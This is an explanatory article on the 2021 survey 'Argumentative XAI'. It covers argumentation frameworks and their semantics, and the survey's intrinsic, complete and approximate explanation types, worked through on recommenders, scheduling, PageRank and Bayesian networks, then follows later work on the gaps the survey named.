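# "Argumentative XAI: A Survey" (IJCAI 2021): its classification, the gaps it named and its later use

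## The survey and the argumentation theory behind it

Explainable AI (XAI) research aims to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Some of this research draws on computational argumentation, the branch of symbolic AI that represents arguments and their conflicts formally and computes which arguments can be accepted. These explanations lay out the considerations for and against an output and how they affect one another. *Argumentative XAI: A Survey* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021) reviews this work in eight pages. It sorts the methods by the kind of system each one explains, the formal framework it uses and the form its explanations take, and ends with a list of open problems.

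### Publication and authors

Kristijonas Čyras, Antonio Rago, Emanuele Albini, Pietro Baroni and Francesca Toni posted a preprint of *Argumentative XAI* on arXiv on 24 May 2021. The paper appeared that August in the survey track of IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (pages 4392 to 4399 of the proceedings). An extended abstract followed in November at XLoKR, a workshop on explainable logic-based knowledge representation. The organisers of XLoKR (2021) kept its proceedings informal and welcomed results already published elsewhere. The abstract summarises the survey but leaves out the forms of explanation for lack of space.

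The survey lists Rago, Albini and Toni at Imperial College London's Department of Computing, Čyras at Ericsson Research in Sweden, and Baroni at the University of Brescia. Its acknowledgements name two funders, the Royal Academy of Engineering and J.P. Morgan. Both sponsor the research chair in argumentation for interactive explainable AI that Toni has held since 2020, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Francesca Toni*. Idle reports in *DoC researcher funded to collaborate with industry on world-leading AI research* that the plan for the chair was to define "argumentative abstractions" for many AI methods and use them to generate dialogues in which people can question a machine's explanation. The survey covers much of the groundwork for such a plan.

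Two of the survey's authors also have ties to Imperial's Centre for eXplainable AI, which the paper does not name. Toni describes herself as its founding leader, and the Centre's staff list, Imperial College London's *People*, includes Rago as an honorary lecturer. Rago's main post is now a lectureship at King's College London.

### Why explain by arguing

Someone who asks why a system produced an output wants reasons, and often wants to know why opposing reasons did not prevail. An argument similarly joins a claim to the reasons for it, and other arguments can challenge it. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, a retrospective written 25 years after the field's founding paper and sharing its title, describes an argument as an answer to the question "Why X?".

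Čyras and colleagues had support for this view from social psychology. In a 1992 journal article, Antaki and Leudar had advocated an argument model of how people explain things in conversation. Čyras and colleagues also saw elements of argument in XAI methods that are not described in those terms. SHAP, a widely used method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, assigns each input feature a positive or negative contribution to the output, which can be read as a reason for or against that output. Contrastive explanations, which address why a system gave one output and not another, likewise give reasons for and against an output.

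Their other reasons were technical. Computational argumentation already had a developed theory and working algorithms. Its arguments can represent almost anything, including pixels in an image, rules in a knowledge base, filters inside a neural network, the assignment of a job to a machine, or a recommendation, so the same tools can serve very different systems. None of this shows that people understand a system better when its explanation takes the form of an argument. The authors wrote only that the match between explanation and argument "appears" to hold, and they thought that assessing some desirable properties of explanations would require experiments with users.

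"Argumentative XAI: A Survey" covers only explanations built from an argumentation framework, meaning a set of arguments, relations between them such as attack and support, and a rule for evaluating them, called a semantics. Including everything that loosely resembles argumentation would have admitted most of XAI. The survey excludes work that relies on an informal notion of argument, as well as models that have arguments and relations but no semantics. SHAP is excluded for this reason, even though its output can look argumentative. The survey also leaves out application domains, which Vassiliades and colleagues covered in a survey from the same year.

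Requiring a semantics is the most consequential of these choices. A list of pros and cons does not settle which side wins, because two readers can weigh it differently. With a semantics, anyone can calculate the winner from the framework and check an explanation against the result.

### Dung's abstract framework

The simplest kind of framework, which most of the others build on, comes from Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Phan Minh Dung wanted a scientific account of the old saying that the one who has the last word laughs best. His framework ignores the content of arguments and records only which arguments attack which.

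An abstract argumentation framework is a pair (Args, attacks), where Args is a set of arguments and attacks ⊆ Args × Args is the set of ordered pairs (x, y) such that x attacks y.

- A set S of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- An argument x is acceptable with respect to S if, for every argument that attacks x, some member of S attacks that attacker. In ordinary words, S defends x.
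- A conflict-free set is admissible if it defends every one of its members.

A semantics then selects extensions, which are sets of arguments that can be accepted together. The most cautious of Dung's semantics yields the grounded extension. To define it, let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the least fixed point of F, that is, the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. Adding arguments to S never removes any from F(S), so applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, produces sets that never shrink. In a finite framework, these sets eventually stop changing, and the final set is the grounded extension.

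A dispute about treatment, simplified from one in the retrospective, shows the calculation at work. Argument *a* is that a patient should receive drug D1 because the guidelines prescribe it. Argument *b* is that the patient should receive D2 because a recent trial found it more effective. Argument *c* is that the trial rests on too little evidence. Suppose that *b* attacks *a* and *c* attacks *b*. Then Args = {a, b, c} and attacks = {(b, a), (c, b)}, and the calculation takes three steps:

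1. F(∅) = {c}. Nothing attacks *c*, so it needs no defence. Both *a* and *b* have attackers, and the empty set has no member to answer them.
2. F({c}) = {a, c}. The only attacker of *a* is *b*, and *c* attacks *b*, so *c* defends *a*. Argument *b* stays out because nothing attacks *c*.
3. F({a, c}) = {a, c}. Nothing changes, and the calculation ends.

The grounded extension is {a, c}. The semantics accepts *c*, rejects *b*, and accepts *a* because *c* defends it. The set {a} is conflict-free but not admissible, because it does not defend *a* against *b*.

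The order in which arguments are accepted provides most of an explanation. *c* is accepted first because no argument attacks it, and *a* is accepted second because *c* was accepted.

Disputes are harder to resolve when attacks form cycles. In the retrospective's full version of the dispute, *a* and *b* attack each other, since each recommends a different drug. A fourth argument, *d*, is that other experts considered the evidence sufficient, and *c* and *d* also attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, so F(∅) is empty and so is the grounded extension. Dung's preferred semantics selects the admissible sets that are not contained in any larger admissible set. Here there are three: {a, c}, {a, d} and {b, d}. The first two favour D1 and the third favours D2. A method that uses the grounded semantics can report only that the matter is unresolved, while one that uses the preferred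 semantics can defend either drug, depending on the extension it picks. The designer's choice of semantics therefore affects what a system can explain as well as what it concludes.

Dung also proved that several existing formalisms are special cases of his theory. They include Reiter's default logic, a system for drawing plausible conclusions from incomplete information, and logic programming with negation as failure, in which a program treats any statement it cannot derive as false. His theory also captures the solutions of the stable marriage problem, in which people must be paired so that no two would rather leave their partners for each other. These results matter to XAI because when a system can be translated into a framework without loss, explanations drawn from the framework also apply to the system.

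### Forms of explanation

An extension determines which arguments are accepted. A person who asks for an explanation usually wants to know what the status of one argument, the topic argument, depends on. Čyras and colleagues tabulated 21 works that define such explanations, 14 for frameworks on their own and seven for software agents that argue. The table below uses each form of explanation to explain the acceptance of *a* in the three-argument framework. Its last column counts the works that use each form, and three works use two forms.

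| Form | Why *a* stands | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-graph, including dispute trees | *b* attacks *a*, and the unattacked *c* attacks *b* | 7 |
| Dialogue | A proponent puts forward *a*, an opponent objects with *b*, and the proponent wins with *c* | 8 |
| Extension | {a, c} | 4 |
| Change | Without *c*, *a* would fall | 4 |
| Structure | The premises and rules inside the arguments | 1 |

A framework with only attacks is a directed graph, with arguments as nodes and attacks as arrows. The sub-graph form of explanation keeps the part of the graph that matters to the topic argument. Given a framework G and a property P of graphs, an explanation of the topic argument *a* is a sub-graph of G that contains *a* and has property P. P is typically the property of being a tree with *a* at its root, attackers and defenders on alternating levels, and unattacked arguments at the leaves.

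The dispute tree is the most popular version. The proponent's argument *a* sits at the root, the opponent's *b* below it and the proponent's *c* below that. Researchers have proved that a dispute tree exists when it should, that it establishes the status of the topic argument, and that every argument in it plays a part in the outcome. The last guarantee matters because a grounded extension can contain irrelevant arguments. If the example also included an unattacked argument that the ward needs more nurses, the grounded extension would contain it, although it has no bearing on the choice of drug, while the dispute tree for *a* would not.

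For the same reason, a bare extension can make a poor explanation. Fan and Toni addressed this in 2015 by allowing only "related admissible" sets, in which every member besides the topic argument helps to defend it. In the example, {a, c} qualifies, but adding the argument about nurses would disqualify it. A topic argument may still have several such explanations. In the survey's own five-argument illustration, both {a, c} and {a, c, e} explain *a*. Extensions also don't show the relations between arguments, so a doctor who sees only {a, c} has to work out that *c* matters because it defeats *b*.

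A dialogue presents those relations in sequence. In the example, the proponent recommends D1 based on the guidelines, the opponent cites the trial, the proponent objects that the trial's evidence is weak, and the opponent has no move left. The rules of such games determine who may say what and when someone has won, so a win for the proponent can amount to a proof that the topic argument stands. Dialogue is the most common form in the survey's table. Four of the seven works on arguing agents use only dialogue, which is unsurprising because those agents communicate with others.

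Explanation by change identifies an alteration to the framework that would reverse the status of the topic argument. Removing *c* from the example leaves only *a* and *b*, with *b* attacking *a*. Then F(∅) = {b} and F({b}) = {b}, so the grounded extension is {b}, which excludes *a*. Deleting only the attack from *c* on *b* makes the grounded extension {b, c}, which also excludes *a*. Each change shows what *a* depends on, but seeing why *a* needed defending also requires looking at *b*.

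All of these are formal objects, and "Argumentative XAI: A Survey" warned that turning them into something a user can read often takes much further work. Some of the methods it reviewed produce sentences or diagrams, and many produce short conversations, which are easy to derive from dispute trees and dialogue games.

### Other families of framework

A framework with only attacks is of limited use for explanation because it cannot directly represent reasons in favour. For example, a film recommender may rate a film highly because the user likes its director. Bipolar frameworks, which Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex introduced in 2005, add a support relation. Researchers have interpreted support in different ways, so bipolar frameworks have several semantics.

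Many AI systems produce scores rather than verdicts, and dividing arguments into accepted and rejected is too coarse for these systems. A gradual semantics assigns each argument a strength, such as a number between 0 and 1. In a quantitative bipolar framework, each argument has an initial strength, and the semantics computes its final strength from that value and its attackers and supporters. Tripolar frameworks, from a 2018 paper by Rago, Cocarascu and Toni, add a third relation that pushes an argument's strength towards a neutral value. Generalised frameworks, which Gabbay described in 2016, allow any number of relations.

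Brewka and Woltran (2010), in *Abstract Dialectical Frameworks*, instead gave each node an acceptance condition, a function that takes the set of accepted parents (the nodes with a link to it) and returns "in" or "out". Dung's framework is the special case in which a node is in exactly when none of its parents is. Their legal example mixes several kinds of dependence: a person is innocent unless she is a murderer, a killer is a murderer unless she acted in self-defence, and self-defence requires a witness who is not known to be a liar. Given a killing and such a witness, self-defence is in, murder is out and innocence is in. A link can even support a node in one context and attack it in another. The drawback is that an explanation may have to include the conditions as well as the graph, and the conditions can be complicated. A node with *n* parents has 2^(2^*n*) possible conditions, or 16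 for two parents.

Structured frameworks specify how each argument is built, whereas the families described so far treat an argument as a point in a graph. In assumption-based argumentation (ABA), an argument uses rules to deduce a conclusion from assumptions that others may dispute. ASPIC+ and defeasible logic programming (DeLP) both build arguments from strict rules, which always hold, and defeasible rules, which normally hold. In all three, attack is the only relation between arguments. ABA and ASPIC+ evaluate arguments by extensions, as Dung did, while DeLP uses dialectical trees, which resemble dispute trees.

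The make-up of a structured argument can itself serve as an explanation, which is the last form in the table above. In the treatment dispute, the abstract framework records only that *c* attacks *b*. A structured version would show *b* as a step from the trial's results to the recommendation of D2, and *c* as an objection to that step. The retrospective calls this an undercutting attack, as opposed to a rebutting attack, in which two arguments have conflicting conclusions. The distinction is useful to the doctor because better evidence from a new trial would answer *c*, whereas a conflict between two recommendations requires a way to rank them.

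Some methods in the survey combine the two approaches. They keep Dung's framework and semantics but use arguments with a particular structure. These arguments may be past cases with known outcomes, deductions from a set of rules, or instances of argument schemes, which are standard patterns of reasoning such as inferring that a statement is true because a witness made it.

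## Three types of argumentative explanation, shown on concrete systems

In their main classification, Čyras and colleagues divide argumentative explanations into three types. An explanation is intrinsic if the system itself reaches its outputs by argumentation. Otherwise it is post-hoc, meaning that someone builds an argumentation framework afterwards to account for the output. A post-hoc explanation is complete if the framework matches the system exactly and approximate if the match is only partial.

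The types differ in how far a reader can trust the explanation to reflect what the system did. An intrinsic explanation shows the system's own reasoning. A complete explanation relies on a proof that the framework and the system always match. An approximate explanation may leave out something that affected the output, so its reader needs to know what the framework omits.

### A film recommender that argues

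*Argument-based mixed recommenders and their application to movie suggestion* (Briguez, Budán and colleagues, 2014) describes a film recommender written in defeasible logic programming. Its rules come in pairs, one in favour of a film and one against it. One pair compares the film's average rating with 3.8 stars, the mean of all ratings in the dataset. The others check whether the film's genre, its lead actor, or both are among those the user most likes or dislikes.

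To decide whether to recommend a film, the program builds arguments from these rules and arranges them in dialectical trees, where each argument's children are the arguments that defeat it. An attack fails if the attacked argument has priority, which depends mainly on a ranking of the rules. Arguments at the leaves are undefeated, and any other argument is undefeated only if all its children are defeated. The program recommends the film if an argument for doing so is undefeated at the root of its tree, and advises against the film if an argument for the opposite conclusion is. Otherwise, the answer is "undecided".

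The survey illustrates the method with a user called Ana, to whom the system does not recommend *Hulk* because an undefeated argument against recommending the film attacks the argument for it. In the text of the original article, however, the system does recommend *Hulk* to Ana, because she likes action films and the actor Jennifer Connelly, and the system ranks these preferences above the film's average rating. The system's one-sentence explanation to Ana gives the actor and the genre as the reasons.

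The ranking of the rules alone could explain the two verdicts. Suppose the argument against *Hulk* is that its rating is below average. If the rating rule ranks highest, this argument defeats the one based on Ana's tastes and nothing defeats it, as in the survey's illustration. If the rule about her tastes ranks highest, the result reverses.

In both cases the tree that determines the outcome also serves as the explanation, so the explanation always matches the reasoning. It can still leave out where the premises came from. For example, the system finds Ana's favourite actors by counting who appears most often in her films, and this step involves no arguments. Briguez and colleagues suggested also showing her the Connelly films she had liked.

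The recommender was tested on 3,000 ratings, each from a different user, drawn from a set of ten million. With the average-rating rules alone, it correctly predicted in 68.6% of cases whether the user liked the film. Adding the rules about genres and actors raised this to 73.5%. The strictest rules, which require a match on both actor and genre, were right in 98% of the recommendations they produced but left 2,849 of the 3,000 cases undecided. The test measured the accuracy of the recommendations, not whether the explanations helped anyone.

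Case-based classification is also intrinsic. In *Data-empowered argumentation for dialectically explainable predictions*, Cocarascu, Stylianou and colleagues (2020) treated past cases with known labels as arguments. They used the resulting framework to label a new case and drew the explanation from a dispute tree.

### Schedules translated into arguments

The survey's main example of a complete explanation comes from Čyras, Letsios and colleagues (2018), in *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling (Full Paper with Proofs)*. The problem is to divide jobs among identical machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. The machines can stand for people, such as nurses sharing tasks on a ward. Optimisation software can find a good schedule, but a user may want to know why a different one would be worse.

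The method turns every possible assignment into an argument. For example, *a*₁₂ is the argument that machine 1 should do job 2. Two arguments attack each other if they give the same job to different machines. A schedule is a set of arguments. It is feasible exactly when the set is a stable extension, meaning that no member attacks another and the set attacks every argument outside it. Giving a job to two machines violates the first condition, and leaving a job unassigned violates the second. The grounded extension would be useless because it is empty whenever there are two or more machines.

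In an invented example, J1 lasts 4 hours, J2 lasts 5 and J3 lasts 3. Machine 1 does J1 and J2, and machine 2 does J3. The corresponding set {*a*₁₁, *a*₁₂, *a*₂₃} is stable, so the schedule is feasible. But machine 1 takes 9 hours and machine 2 takes 3. Swapping J2 and J3 would change these times to 7 and 5, so all the work would finish after 7 hours.

To represent such improvements, the method changes the attacks. Let *C*ᵢ be the finishing time of machine *i* and *p*ⱼ the length of job *j*. For each job *j* on a machine *i* that finishes last, and each other machine *k*, the method makes two checks:

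- **Moving a job:** if *C*ᵢ > *C*ₖ + *p*ⱼ, machine *k* could take on job *j* and still finish before *C*ᵢ. The method deletes the attack from *a*ᵢⱼ on *a*ₖⱼ.
- **Swapping two jobs:** if machine *k* has a shorter job *l* and *C*ᵢ + *p*ₗ > *C*ₖ + *p*ⱼ, exchanging the two jobs would be an improvement. The method adds an attack from *a*ₖₗ on *a*ᵢⱼ.

For the swap of J2 and J3, the check is 9 + 3 > 3 + 5, which is true, so *a*₂₃ now attacks *a*₁₂. Both arguments belong to the schedule's set, which therefore contains a conflict and is no longer stable. The new attack is the explanation, and a template turns it into a sentence saying that swapping jobs 2 and 3 would improve the schedule. With these job lengths, the method finds four possible improvements:

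| Improvement | Change to the framework | New finishing time |
|---|---|---|
| Move J1 to machine 2 | *a*₁₁ no longer attacks *a*₂₁ | 7 |
| Move J2 to machine 2 | *a*₁₂ no longer attacks *a*₂₂ | 8 |
| Swap J1 and J3 | *a*₂₃ attacks *a*₁₁ | 8 |
| Swap J2 and J3 | *a*₂₃ attacks *a*₁₂ | 7 |

Users can also impose their own decisions. If a nurse cannot do a task, the argument for that assignment attacks itself, so no stable extension contains it. If a nurse must do a task, the method removes all attacks on the argument, so every stable extension includes it.

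Čyras, Letsios and colleagues proved that a schedule's set is stable in the altered framework exactly when the schedule is feasible and no such move or swap would improve it. This exact match makes the explanation complete, but it does not guarantee that the schedule is optimal. Suppose one machine has jobs of 10, 4 and 4 hours and another has jobs of 7, 7 and 2. They finish after 18 and 16 hours, and neither moving one job nor swapping two would help. Exchanging both 4-hour jobs for one 7-hour job, however, would let both machines finish after 17 hours. The researchers accepted this limit because finding optimal schedules is computationally hard, whereas checking for single moves and swaps takes time proportional to at most *n*²*m*² for *n* jobs and *m* machines.

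The match is also with the scheduling problem, not the software that solves it, so an explanation can show that a schedule is poor and how to improve it, but not how the software arrived at it.

For PageRank, which scores web pages by the links pointing to them, the framework reproduces the algorithm's actual scores. A page passes on part of its score, divided equally among the pages it links to. In *PageRank as an Argumentation Semantics* (2020), Albini, Baroni and colleagues first treated pages as arguments and links as support. They defined a semantics that returned the PageRank scores, but it lacked properties they wanted. Two supporters of equal strength could contribute different amounts if one page had more outgoing links than the other.

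They solved this by making each link an argument too. Links from the same page attack each other because the page's score is divided among them. If a page has strength *s* and *k* outgoing links, each link argument has strength √*d* · *s*/*k*, where *d* is PageRank's damping factor, usually 0.85. The page at the other end receives √*d* times that amount, or *d* · *s*/*k*, the same as in PageRank. Albini and colleagues proved that the strengths of the page arguments always equal the PageRank scores.

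The extra arguments make the explanation more informative. In the paper's Wikipedia example, the article on Celtic music contributes more to the score of the article on Celtic people than the article on Scottish people does. The article on Scottish people looks like the main source because it scores highly and links to the one on Celtic people, but it has many outgoing links and passes little along each one.

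### What a Bayesian network loses in translation

A Bayesian network represents uncertain facts as variables, connects them with arrows, and gives each variable a table of probabilities. Timmer, Meyer and colleagues (2016), in *A Two-phase Method for Extracting Explanatory Arguments from Bayesian Networks*, wanted to make such networks readable for lawyers and judges. They start from a variable of interest and build a support graph that shows which other variables could bear on it.

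In a small example about a criminal case, the variable of interest is whether the suspect committed the crime. A motive makes the crime more likely, and a psychological report may reveal the motive. A DNA match points to the suspect, but an identical twin would produce the same match. In the support graph, the motive, the DNA match and the twin all support the crime variable, and the report supports the motive. The survey's example of an approximate explanation is a graph of this kind, which contains only support relations.

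Most obviously, the graph omits the probabilities, and without them "support" can mislead. According to the network's tables, the probability that the suspect committed the crime is about 3.5% before any evidence and about 78% after a DNA match. If the suspect turns out to have an identical twin, it falls back to 3.5%, because the twin fully accounts for the match. The twin is therefore strong evidence in the suspect's favour, although the graph shows it as support for the suspect's guilt. A link in the graph means only that one variable may raise or lower belief in another.

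The graph also ignores which facts have been observed. Once the motive is known, the psychological report adds nothing to the case for the crime, but the path from the report remains in the graph. The graph omits the direction of the network's arrows too, though the method's developers regard this as an advantage. Reversing an arrow can leave the probabilistic relationships unchanged, and they proved that networks that differ only in this way produce the same support graph.

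The second phase of the method, which the survey's example does not show, restores much of the missing information. Timmer and colleagues remove the parts of the graph that the evidence makes irrelevant, build arguments from the rest, and calculate their strengths from the network's probabilities. If strength is defined as probability given the evidence, the accepted arguments always have the most probable conclusions. The complete method is therefore much more faithful than the support graph alone, although it works only for variables with two possible values.

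The resulting arguments still hide some of the reasoning. Each one combines the evidence for and against its conclusion, which holds "because or despite" the premises. The measure of strength also affects what a reader learns. A second example, based on a real lawsuit over a car crash, concerns whether the driver was speeding. One measure shows how much the evidence changes the odds, which is a factor of only 2.8 in favour of "not speeding". The other gives the final odds, which are about 280,000 to 1 against speeding because the network gives speeding an extremely low prior probability. *A framework to explain Bayesian models*, which proposes a different method, places this work among studies that examine the interactions between arguments only "superficially".

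The film recommender in *Argumentation-Based Recommendations* (Rago, Cocarascu and Toni, 2018) is another approximate case. It predicts a user's rating of a film from similar users' ratings and from the user's apparent opinion of the film's actors, directors and genres. To explain a prediction, it labels each connection as attacking, supporting or neutralising, depending on whether the influence is negative, positive or neutral. The labels omit the weight of each influence. On 528 films, between 93% and 95% of its predictions were within one star of the true rating, compared with at most 88% for six standard methods. A 2020 version offered more kinds of explanation and used only attack and support. *When factorization meets argumentation* (2024) reports better results than either version on real-world datasets.

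### What the survey's catalogue contains

Čyras and colleagues acknowledged that their three types are "not crisp" and that some methods could count as hybrids, but they did not say which ones, and their table assigns each work a single type. Rago's recommender shows why the boundary can be hard to draw. Rago and colleagues presented its predicted ratings as a semantics for their framework, so the strengths of the arguments match the system's outputs, as they do for PageRank. However, anyone can recalculate the PageRank scores from the framework and its semantics, while recalculating the recommender's predictions also requires ratings and weights that the framework does not contain.

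The table lists 24 works, distributed as follows:

| Kind of system | Intrinsic | Complete | Approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Classification | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Probabilistic methods | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Decision making | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Knowledge-based systems | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Planning and scheduling | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Logic programming | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **All works** | **9** | **9** | **6** |
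| **Works by a survey author** | **3** | **4** | **3** |

Eight of the nine complete explanations are for systems that already consist of explicit rules, constraints or decision criteria; the ninth is for PageRank. Five of the six approximate ones are for recommenders, classifiers or probabilistic methods. This pattern is plausible, since logical rules are easier to translate exactly into arguments than numerical calculations are. Only six works concern classification or probabilistic methods, a shortage that "Argumentative XAI: A Survey" identifies as a gap.

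The reliability of these patterns depends on how the works were selected. The survey calls itself "comprehensive" but also describes its task as "cataloguing representative approaches", a more modest aim. It doesn't report a search protocol (databases, search terms or dates) or how many works were considered and rejected. Readers know some of the criteria, such as the requirement for a semantics, but not how candidates were found or how works were chosen from those that qualified.

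The survey's table leaves out at least some related work. A 2018 paper by Rago and colleagues discussed three recommenders based on defeasible logic programming, by Chesñevar and colleagues (2009), Briguez and colleagues (2014) and Teze and colleagues (2015). The table includes only the one by Briguez and colleagues, although Rago and Toni co-wrote both the 2018 paper and the survey. There may have been a good reason, such as a lack of emphasis on explanation in the other two, but the survey does not give one.

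Ten of the 24 works share at least one author with the survey, and Toni is an author of all ten. The proportion is higher for classification and probabilistic methods, at four out of six. This could reflect how active the group was in a small field, or the authors may have included the work they knew best. Without a protocol, there is no way to tell.

One clear example is enough to show that a type of explanation exists, so the classification does not depend on how the survey selected its examples. The counts for each type reflect what the survey included in its eight pages, so they are weak evidence of how common each type was in the field as a whole.

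## The gaps the survey named and the work done on them since

Čyras and colleagues ended their survey with a roadmap. They wanted more study of the properties of argumentative explanations, better ways to compute them, and wider use of them, especially in machine learning. They also asked whether logic-based and counterfactual explanations could be recast as arguments.

The survey's authors did much of the later work themselves. Of eight studies since 2021 that bear on these gaps, seven share an author with the survey. Toni co-wrote six of them and Čyras the seventh. So some of this progress comes from a group following its own plan, though these eight studies don't cover the whole field.

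### Properties and tests with people

Čyras and colleagues found that researchers had studied the properties of argumentation frameworks thoroughly, but not those of the explanations drawn from them. One exception was fidelity, a proven exact match between framework and system, as in the scheduling method. Another was Liao and van der Torre's 2020 study of explanations in the form of extensions. The survey found even less work on how people receive explanations. The scheduling researchers had considered whether people could mentally process their explanations, and Rago's group had considered transparency and trust in film recommendations.

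Formal guarantees have since become more common. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón, 2023) examines how to explain why an update to a framework reverses the order of two arguments ranked by final strength. An explanation is a set of changed arguments that accounts for the reversal. The researchers proved that every reversal has at least one non-empty explanation, and that if the order stays the same, the only minimal explanation is the empty set.

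The same method can explain why a single argument's strength fell to or below a threshold. To explain why argument *c* dropped to 1 or less, the user adds a dummy argument with strength 1 and no links, then asks why *c* no longer outranks it. These proofs cover only the framework. They don't establish that it represents another system correctly or that a person would understand the answer.

Later work is weaker on user testing. The papers on the newer classifiers and counterfactual methods described below measure accuracy, formal properties and computing time, but not whether users understood or trusted the explanations.

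### Computing which arguments stand

Čyras and colleagues wrote that an explanation can require up to three computing tasks. For a post-hoc explanation, the system must first build an argumentation framework from the system it explains. For any explanation, it must decide which arguments to accept and then extract the explanation from the framework. Some methods were already efficient, for example because they used the grounded extension, but Čyras and colleagues wanted a more systematic study.

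Later work on neural networks addresses the first task. In assumption-based argumentation, deciding whether an assumption belongs to at least one stable extension is NP-complete, so exact programs can take a very long time on large frameworks. In *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Assumption-Based Argumentation*, Gehlot, Rapberger and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the answer instead.

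A graph neural network repeatedly updates each node of a graph with information from its neighbours, so the researchers had to turn each framework into a graph. Translating a framework into one of Dung's abstract frameworks can make it exponentially larger, so they instead created a node for every statement and every rule. Links run from premises to rules, from rules to conclusions, and from each statement to any assumption it contradicts. In the paper's example, *b* yields *p*, and *p* and *c* together contradict *a*. The graph preserves this joint attack on *a*. The network then estimates the probability that each assumption is acceptable.

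The data consisted of 19,500 generated frameworks and 380 from ICCMA 2023, a competition for argumentation software. An exact solver supplied the correct answers, and the researchers kept a quarter of the frameworks for testing. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted acceptances that are correct) with recall (the share of acceptable assumptions that the network finds). The baseline was an existing network for abstract frameworks.

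| Test set | Best new network (F1) | Baseline (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 small ICCMA frameworks | 0.735 | 0.504 |
| All 95 ICCMA frameworks | 0.713 | Could not process the larger ones |
| ICCMA and generated frameworks, 4,970 in total | 0.658 | Could not process the larger ones |

The paper's abstract correctly gives 0.71 as the best score on the ICCMA frameworks, but its introduction and conclusion report it for the small frameworks, which does not match the detailed results. The comparison also somewhat favours the new networks, because they trained on frameworks like those in the test, while the baseline kept the weights it had learned from abstract frameworks.

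For explanation, precision matters more than the overall score, because an explanation built on a wrongly accepted assumption would justify a claim that the framework does not support. Across all the ICCMA frameworks, the best network found 96% of the acceptable assumptions, but about four in ten of the assumptions it predicted to be acceptable were not.

Gehlot and colleagues also used the predictions to build whole extensions. Their algorithm accepts the most probable assumption, simplifies the framework, and repeats until it finishes or reaches a contradiction. Early mistakes affect later steps, so F1 falls from 0.85 on frameworks with 10 statements to about 0.58 on large ones. On 15 of the hardest frameworks, the algorithm took 192 seconds on average, with an F1 of 0.68. The exact solver took 435 seconds and made no errors, so the speedup is modest for the accuracy lost.

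This line of research began before the survey. In *Deep Learning for Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (2020), Craandijk and Bex introduced a network that predicted acceptance in abstract frameworks almost perfectly, with correlation scores between 0.997 and 1. In *Graph Convolutional Networks and Graph Attention Networks for Approximating Arguments Acceptability* (2024), Cibier and Mailly, who did not work on the survey, reported networks that were competitive with the best entrants in ICCMA 2023. Gehlot and colleagues extended the approach to structured arguments and did not cite the survey. Their work helps with a problem on the survey's roadmap, though they did not set out to answer it. It does not make it easier to build frameworks or extract explanations.

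### Classifiers that argue from examples

Čyras and colleagues thought machine learning created the strongest demand for explanations but found few argumentative methods for it. They saw a natural connection between argumentation and machine learning because supervised learning already uses examples for and against a concept. Two later image classifiers make that connection explicit.

Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2025) developed *ProtoArgNet* from networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with learned prototypes. Such networks can explain a result in the form "this looks like that". ProtoArgNet adds reasons against a class, in the form "this differs from that", and can remove connections to shorten its explanations. Its developers report that it outperformed other methods based on prototypical parts on several datasets.

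Gould and Toni (2026), in *Deep Arguing*, used whole training examples as arguments. Their classifier works in five steps:

1. **Choosing cases.** A clustering algorithm picks representative training examples, and each becomes an argument for its own label. The system adds one target argument per class, which stands for the claim that the new input belongs to that class.
2. **Scoring them.** One neural network gives each argument an initial strength between 0 and 1. Another extracts *d* numerical features from each case. The degree to which case *x* is more "exceptional" than case *y* is *w*(*x*, *y*) = max(0, (1/*d*) Σₗ [2 · sigmoid(α(*f*ₗ(*x*) − *f*ₗ(*y*))) − 1]), where *f*ₗ is the *l*-th feature, α is a constant and the sigmoid function converts any number to one between 0 and 1.
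3. **Linking them.** A case supports less exceptional cases with the same label and attacks those with a different label. The link becomes weaker if another relevant case lies between the two, which removes redundant links.
4. **Adding the new input.** The input attacks each case *y* with weight 1 − *w*(input, *y*). It therefore weakens the cases that the system considers irrelevant to it.
5. **Calculating strengths.** An argument's strength is its initial strength plus the weighted strengths of its supporters, minus those of its attackers, with negative results set to 0. The system repeats this calculation for a fixed number of rounds and predicts the class whose target argument ends up strongest.

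Suppose the system has to classify a photo using two cases, a ship and a truck, each with an initial strength of 0.8. The photo has strength 1 and attacks the ship with weight 0.1 and the truck with weight 0.9. The ship's strength falls to 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The truck's would be 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so it is set to 0 and the truck's links have no effect. If both targets start at 0.5 and the ship's links to them have weight 0.5, the ship target rises to 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85 and the truck target falls to 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15. The system predicts a ship.

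Training adjusts both neural networks together, because every step is differentiable, and it penalises cycles and unnecessary links. The main baseline was the same kind of feature-extracting network followed by an ordinary classification layer. These are the F1 scores, in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset | Deep Arguing | Ordinary network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
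| Bank | 76.8 | 77.4 | 72.3 |
| Chess | 75.9 | 82.4 | 56.5 |
| Covertype | 67.1 | 67.3 | 54.2 |
| Glioma | 82.3 | 81.4 | 82.0 |
| Higgs | 76.7 | 77.9 | 70.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 84.0 | 82.7 | – |
| MNIST (images) | 96.3 | 93.5 | – |
| Fashion MNIST (images) | 84.8 | 81.4 | – |

Deep Arguing is nearly as accurate as the ordinary network except on Chess, where it trails by 6.5 points. Its lead on MNIST and Fashion MNIST is uncertain because the ordinary network's scores varied by about five points between runs. Deep Arguing handles more data than its predecessor, Gradual AA-CBR, which scored 34.1 on Glioma and ran out of time on the other five tabular datasets.

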